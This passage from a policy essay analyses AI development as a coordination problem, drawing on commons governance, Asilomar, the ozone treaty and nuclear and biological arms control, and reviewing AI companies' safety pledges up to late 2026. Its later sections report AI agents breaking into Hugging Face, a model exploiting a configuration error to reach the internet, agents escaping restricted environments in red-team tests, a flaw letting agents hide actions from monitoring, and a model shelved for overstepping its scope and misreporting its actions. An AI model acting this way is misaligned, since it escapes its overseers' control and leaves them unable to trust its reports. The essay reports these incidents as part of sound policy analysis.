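AI development partly satisfies the first principle. There are few frontier developers, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a new developer would find it hard to stay hidden. However, the citizens of Törbel could refuse newcomers, and existing AI developers cannot. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, also lets outsiders build on its work. The families who sent cows to Törbel's pasture were the ones who suffered if it was overgrazed, whereas most of the people exposed to an AI accident have no say in what developers do.

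Monitoring is a greater difficulty. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, ended years of conflict over the best fishing sites by drawing lots every September. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, when the fish reverse direction and the boats start moving west. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, the agreement is not legally binding, and the fishers enforce it with social pressure and occasionally threats of violence. A boat in the wrong place is easy to notice, especially for the crew whose turn it is, but an AI developer has no similar way to notice that a rival has skipped a safety test. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's award draws the lesson from her work that insiders monitor better than outsiders. The rival's own engineers are the insiders best placed to know about a skipped test, but they depend on the company for their pay.

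Developers also lack graduated sanctions, since they have no common body that can fine one of them. A mild first penalty makes sense in Törbel because one extra cow does little harm and the owner may have made a mistake. But if a developer deployed a system it could not control, the first offence might do so much harm that there would be no later one to punish more severely. Graduated penalties would therefore suit smaller, earlier breaches, such as a late safety report or a refusal to admit an inspector.

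Even a well-designed agreement among developers would need governments not to interfere. A government that wanted its own companies to win could undermine it, much as politicians did in Mawelle.

### Four attempts to restrain a technology

Some scientists and governments have tried to restrain technologies that were new, dangerous and spreading across borders. Four attempts are especially well known.

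| | Who gained by defecting? | Could others see it? | What did compliance cost? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asilomar conference, 1975** | A laboratory that finished first | Usually, because scientists publish their methods | Some delay and special laboratories | Most researchers complied, and the rules were later relaxed |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Producers that supplied the banned chemicals | Usually, from trade and air samples | Modest, because substitutes were available | Countries phased out almost all production |
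| **Nuclear control, from 1946** | A state that wanted the bomb for security or power | Often, because bomb material requires large plants | Giving up a deterrent | The first plan failed, and a later treaty helped to limit the spread |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | A state that kept a secret arsenal | Rarely | Little for states that saw no use for the weapons | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |

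### Asilomar: scientists pause their own work

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes from a cancer virus. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

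No serious breach of the 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments is known. Researchers lost only about seven months, and a secret experiment would have been little use to a scientist who needed to publish it. Once rules were in place, anyone who broke them could also lose funding.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria soon tested those rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the Institutes had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work. A Harvard group had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain because the rules required the strictest containment for human genes. Genentech, founded in 1976, built its insulin genes chemically, which the rules did not cover, and won the race in 1978. The Asilomar system survived, but competition rewarded the team that found a way to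 avoid the strictest precautions.

### Why the ozone treaty changed its members' incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production and consumption of CFCs, and later to end both.

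No authority above states can make them join a treaty or obey it, so Barrett (1994) asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* what countries could achieve with agreements that no outside party would enforce. In a simple example, ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 2.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 7.5, but a country that stays out while the other nine cut gains 9.

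If treaty members cut only when this benefits them as a group, the only treaty that lasts has three members. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, because cutting would cost each of them 2.5 and bring each a benefit of only 2. The country that left would therefore lose its gain of 0.5. A fourth member could leave and still benefit from the other three's cuts. Three cuts produce only 30 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. If a cut costs 5.5 instead of 2.5, a treaty with six members lasts and achieves 60 per cent, but of a smaller total gain. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. In such cases, only severe penalties deter free riding, and these often hurt the countries that impose them.

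The Montreal Protocol changed this calculation by banning trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. In the example, suppose a country loses 0.5 for each country it can no longer trade with. If the other nine have joined, the tenth now gets 4.5 by staying out and 7.5 by joining. If only five others have joined, it gets 2.5 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. The tipping point is six other members, so the decision to join becomes a stag hunt.

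Barrett thinks that countries believed the threat of a ban because members would have benefited from carrying it out. Without a ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and cancelled some of the members' cuts. Members never had to impose the ban. When Russia later threatened to break the treaty, other members implied that they would restrict its trade, and this was enough.

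The treaty also made joining cheaper. Developing countries had to reach the same final limits as rich ones, but had more time. From 1990 a fund financed by rich countries paid developing countries' compliance costs, and it had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett considers such payments important for fairness, because otherwise the trade ban would also punish countries that had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. The treaty closed the market for CFCs but created one for replacements, which the companies that made CFCs were best placed to develop and sell.

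Atmospheric measurements could also reveal defection. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, had no comparable incentives. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. But this penalty in effect depended on the offender's cooperation, because the country could hold out for a generous new target or miss that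 one too.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel. In 2003 the United States lifted tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules, shortly before the European Union was due to retaliate against products such as Florida citrus fruit. The European Union could retaliate without American consent.

Adding a trade ban to a climate treaty would be much harder than adding one to the CFC treaty was. Almost everything countries trade causes some greenhouse gas emissions, and working out the amount for each product would be close to impossible. A broad ban would also damage the countries imposing it and might start a trade war. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett said the 2015 Paris Agreement has the same basic weakness because it does not assure countries that others will do their part.

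The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because of the problem it addressed. Ozone loss threatened every country with more skin cancer, and preventing it was fairly cheap, whereas gradual climate change would leave some countries better off. Some economists have argued that such treaties merely record what governments would have done anyway. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared the CFC emissions implied by cooperation with those implied without it, and reached the opposite conclusion about Montreal.

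An AI agreement could imitate the trade ban if its members controlled something outsiders needed, such as advanced chips. Finding an equivalent of the CFC substitutes would be harder. A CFC maker could sell a safer chemical that did the same job, but an AI developer asked to slow down may have no safer product of equal value to sell.

### Nuclear weapons: a failed plan and a partial success

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every stage of nuclear production that could lead to a bomb. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Negotiations stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own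 bomb in 1949.

This was a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have exposed its military secrets to a country that still had the bomb if it opened its territory first, and the United States would have had to trust a rival it could not yet inspect if it disarmed first. Historians disagree about whether either government wanted a deal on terms the other could accept, so a better order of steps might not have saved the plan.

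The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, but required them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in exchange for access to civil nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2025 nine states had them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

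Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because enriching uranium or producing plutonium requires specialised plants and materials that they can track. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the sites it had declared. The programme's extent became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a stronger agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but each state could choose whether to accept it.

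The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The United States protected allies that might otherwise have built bombs, and in the 1970s it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their efforts to build them. This is consistent with Barrett's theory, since these countries had strong reasons to comply apart from the treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the leading nuclear powers from racing each other. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide grew from about 38,000 in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986. The two superpowers made large cuts only later, under separate agreements. The treaty is therefore better evidence that leading powers can keep others from catching up than that they can slow themselves down.

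### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, so it gave up little by complying.

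The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and used new genetic techniques to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether to believe them. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

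Distrust may have contributed to the cheating. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a trick. If Soviet leaders believed this too, inspections might have reassured them as well as exposed their cheating. But biological laboratories are difficult to inspect, since the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon and its staff can hide the evidence quickly. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would miss cheats and put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

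Training the largest AI models, like producing nuclear fuel, requires big facilities that are hard to hide. But once a model exists, people can copy, modify and use it in private with much less equipment, which makes misuse about as hard to detect as a biological weapons programme in a vaccine laboratory.

### Hope, objections and the limits of analogy

Wulfsohn, writing for AI Impacts (2016), sees hope in the taboo against using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, even against countries without them. He thinks a similar taboo might form around very capable AI, perhaps supported by a treaty, if the governments able to build it understood the danger equally well. But a taboo on use would come too late if, as Ash argued, building an uncontrollable AI is the same act as using it. The ozone case offers a different reason for hope, since Barrett points out that protecting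 the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) mentions Asilomar as a precedent for managing the risks of new technology, but argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific rivals may. Its example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The insulin race partly supports this objection. But the makers of CFCs were commercial rivals too, and they could accept a ban that applied to all of them and left them something profitable to sell. Commercial competition makes restraint harder mainly when complying means giving up the profit. Frontier AI companies would often have to give it up, and far more money is at stake than there was in recombinant DNA in 1975.

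Speed is another weakness of the comparison. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and 22 between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stronger nuclear inspections took almost 30 more years. In Gan's scenario, racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. The scientists who organised Asilomar acted within months, but they were asking a small profession for a short pause. The villages in Ostrom's book could improve their rules over generations because they could survive a bad year on the pasture.

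Four cases are also too few to show which features led to success or failure. The Montreal Protocol combined a trade ban, a fund, affordable substitutes and a danger that everyone shared. Since members never imposed the ban, nobody can say how many countries would have joined without it. These cases are famous because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, and they may be unlike the many proposals for restraint that never reached a conference or a treaty. Ostrom's cases similarly come from communities that researchers had chosen to study.

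Secret cheating also distorts the record. An observer in 1978 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because the Soviet programme was still hidden. If nobody could have detected a breach, a good record of compliance is weak evidence that any agreement, including one between AI developers, is working.

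## What AI companies promised and what they did, 2018 to early 2026

Most of the safety promises AI companies have made are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires them to make. A company usually makes such a promise years before keeping it would require a major sacrifice. The company's behavior as that time approaches is some of the best available evidence on the commitment problem.

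### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

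A leader that trusted this promise could use its lead to work on safety without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project shared its values, took enough care and was close to success, and the charter gave outsiders no right to invoke the clause. The clause also applies only if somebody else gets close first. Two companies that are level would not trigger it, although Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that rivals who know they are level take almost no precautions.

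In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited the clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns among the arrangements that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It removed the cap in 2025, when it restructured as a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to the restructuring on several conditions. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. These conditions gave public officials some power to hold OpenAI to its mission, but halting a release is a much smaller step than helping a competitor finish first.

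In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work and omitted the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That overstates the evidence, because Altman did not announce a repeal and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. But OpenAI's June public policy agenda names the five principles as the guide to its work. Their nearest equivalent to the clause is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain this omission. The clause may still be formally in force, but no rival could sensibly rely on it.

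### The request for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Critics replied that a pause would hold back innovation and give an advantage to anyone who did not stop.

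No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company kept improving GPT-4. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk himself announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, which released a chatbot in November.

The laboratories broke no promise, because they had made none. Their conduct also doesn't show whether they would have accepted a pause that bound everyone, because nobody offered them one. A laboratory that stopped would have had no assurance that the others would stop too, and without that assurance a developer would continue in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

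### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, promised more than its rivals. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to its models' capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the central commitment was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

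Anthropic's board could change the policy, and no outsider could stop it. The first version also let Anthropic loosen the policy in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

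The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records smaller retreats before the large one. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because three months had left too little time for better tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month.

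Anthropic defended the last of these changes by arguing that the main danger at ASL-3 was many users getting help with biological or chemical weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model than from an employee who had stolen the model. But the company lowered the standard just before it was due to apply, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing out of a commitment.

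Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards required for more capable models on its own. For instance, the highest security standard in a RAND report was "currently not possible", and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

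The policy calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

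Gan's model only partly supports this argument, because in it one lab's restraint still lowers the risk, though much less than a common rule would. But the model assumes that all labs are equally careful, whereas Anthropic believes it is more careful than most. Tan's model suggests that this belief deserves scrutiny, because any company that holds it has an extra reason to keep going, whether or not it is true.

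Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had forced the company to stop, and concedes that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". However, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standards in that time without something equivalent to a pause, possibly lasting years. A company facing a commitment problem would withdraw its promise at this point, but so would one that had made a mistaken forecast in 2023. Karnofsky says the change was mainly about correcting flaws in the policy's design.

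The change also came during a dispute with the Pentagon that put a $200 million defence contract at risk. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites an unnamed source who denied any connection.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many people who follow the company closely think it did. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot. The news site Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he had never trusted the policy, and a reader of Mowshowitz's essay asked for evidence that Yudkowsky had called it empty in advance.

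Karnofsky replies that nobody should have read the policy as an unconditional promise. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, develop the idea of such policies, and METR's first post on them recommended an escape clause. The clause would let a developer continue scaling if others' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. In a discussion of his post, a commenter quoted an earlier description of such policies, under which developers would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as containing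 an unstated exception for cases where rivals did not delay.

Anthropic had the right to change its policy, so it probably did not break the policy's terms. But the change was still a loss for any employee, investor or rival who believed in 2023 that Anthropic would stop at a certain point. They were relying on a commitment that the company's board could vote to remove.

Karnofsky also disagrees with the language of the policy he helped write. He does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Yet he allows that slowing down might be right if the other developers were certain to do the same, which he considers implausible. A player in a stag hunt who has little trust in the others would reason the same way.

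### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already made some of the companies' safeguards depend on what competitors did.

| | What rivals would have to do | What the company would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 2025** | Develop or release a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk overall, and stay more protective than the rival |
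| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Fail to adopt similar protections | The clause sets no minimum |
| **Anthropic, 2026** | Come close enough to end any significant lead, without all having strong safeguards | Carry out its own plans and publish reports on the risks |

A promise that depends on what others do can be a sensible form of cooperation. In a stag hunt, a company that promises to match its rivals gives them a reason to be careful. But the same promise lets the company avoid its commitment if it alone judges what its rivals have done and has no obligations after that.

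OpenAI's clause comes closest to conditional cooperation, because using it would require a public announcement and OpenAI would have to keep a minimum level of safeguards. That minimum could be low, however, because it depends on the offending rival's safeguards. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI could in principle drop most of its own, provided it judged that doing so would barely change the overall risk. Google DeepMind's clause has a reasonable basis, since protecting one company's models does little good if equally dangerous ones are easy to steal elsewhere. But the clause is so general that outsiders would struggle to show that the company had misused it.

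In its policy, Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay in the case most people worry about, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. If a rival has only found a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

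Suppose two companies adopted the second promise word for word. If both already had strong safeguards, each would have to keep them, but if neither did, neither would have to introduce them. Both companies would be keeping their word in either case, so the promise does not help them get from the bad outcome to the good one. It could protect existing cooperation, provided each company could see what the other was doing.

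Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' systems already create danger, its policy requires it to explain the comparison in its risk report and to get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. Both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

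In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers could slow down together. According to the Los Angeles Times, it acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer would gain enormously by quietly continuing. This is some evidence that the company wants the verification its conditional promises depend on, but a company gives up little by calling for a joint pause while one remains unlikely.

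### Checking the White House and Seoul commitments

It is hard to tell whether companies kept the promises described so far, because the conditions that would have required them to act were never clearly met. Two sets of joint commitments include more that outsiders can check.

Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on systems' limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The original seven signatories did better on average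 than those that joined later. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score the same as one with none, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. A company can also earn points by describing a practice that it carries out badly. The study is most useful as a measure of how little outsiders can verify.

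The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic was one of these companies, and its 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with this promise, which makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no body can rule that a company has exceeded them.

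By late 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice from each of the others would score 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on tolerable risk or specified the capabilities at which development would pause, so most companies had not turned the most demanding part of the Seoul promise into a rule that anyone could apply. The grades measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether companies followed them.

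Disputes arise even over simple duties. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### What companies would have done anyway

The largest gap in this record is what the companies would have done without their promises, which nobody can observe. Companies choose what to promise and may mostly promise what they already plan to do. A high compliance score would then be weak evidence that promises affect conduct. A promise may also have changed a company's conduct for years before the company abandoned it.

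The best evidence of an effect comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that, without something like the scaling policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to users who try to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because the policy required them. The work also needed many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and a written standard gave them a common goal. This is the judgement of someone who helped design such policies, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

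Anthropic also claims a wider influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. The timing is consistent with this claim, but governments were pressing all the companies on safety in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety teams that might have produced similar frameworks without Anthropic's example.

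In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but said it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which allows a partial test of the pledge's effect. If those protections weaken, the pledge was probably holding them in place. If they last, it would be difficult to tell whether the reason was Anthropic's own convictions, its customers or the new laws.

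## The attempt to slow frontier AI development in 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked for help slowing down together. What the companies did next is the closest thing to a field test of the theories above, although nobody controlled the conditions.

### A request for the means to slow down

The employees made their request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement.

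The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

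A public list of names could give players in a stag hunt the trust they lack, though it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing also cost the employees' companies no revenue and did not commit the companies to anything.

### Amodei's three steps

A series of accidents then made the subject more urgent. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed by the companies by 18 September. The break-ins by Google's models happened in May, and Google disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

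In mid-September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable swarm might do. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

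Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, because the AI systems of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In Gan's model, too, delay is worthwhile only if developers learn about safety while they wait.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because the law makes some forms of cooperation between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

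Starting with evaluators makes sense if secrecy is the main obstacle, as it can be in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

Martin says in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview with a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* quotes Altman's reply, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Musk responded favourably. Google's agreement was not very surprising, since Hassabis had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it.

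Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But a player who would slow down with that assurance is in a stag hunt. Martin also points to financial pressure, which assurance between rivals would not remove. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay.

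### OpenAI's September pause

About a week after the essay appeared, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of the company's research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and the company's internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

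During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred its models from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had meanwhile found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified this.

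In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement. Self-improvement here means the ability to speed up the development of new AI, which was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down.

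OpenAI gave something up with both decisions, but it had its own reasons for them. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, and customers don't want a model that goes beyond its instructions. In public goods game terms, OpenAI could expect to get back a good part of its contribution. It also asked nothing of its rivals in return. The pause and the shelved release are therefore evidence that a developer will stop to fix a fault in its own systems, which is a much weaker claim than that it will give up an advantage for a shared benefit.

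### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

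The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. In Han and colleagues' model, pledges of this kind soon become uninformative. A company that broke the accord might still lose customers' trust or the president's goodwill, so the penalty is probably above zero, but rivals can't easily count on a penalty that depends on a president's goodwill. No Chinese developer signed the accord. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

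### Three launches in ten days

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had endorsed pacing in September, but the companies kept launching models that autumn. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and it replaced one that Google had introduced on 1 October.

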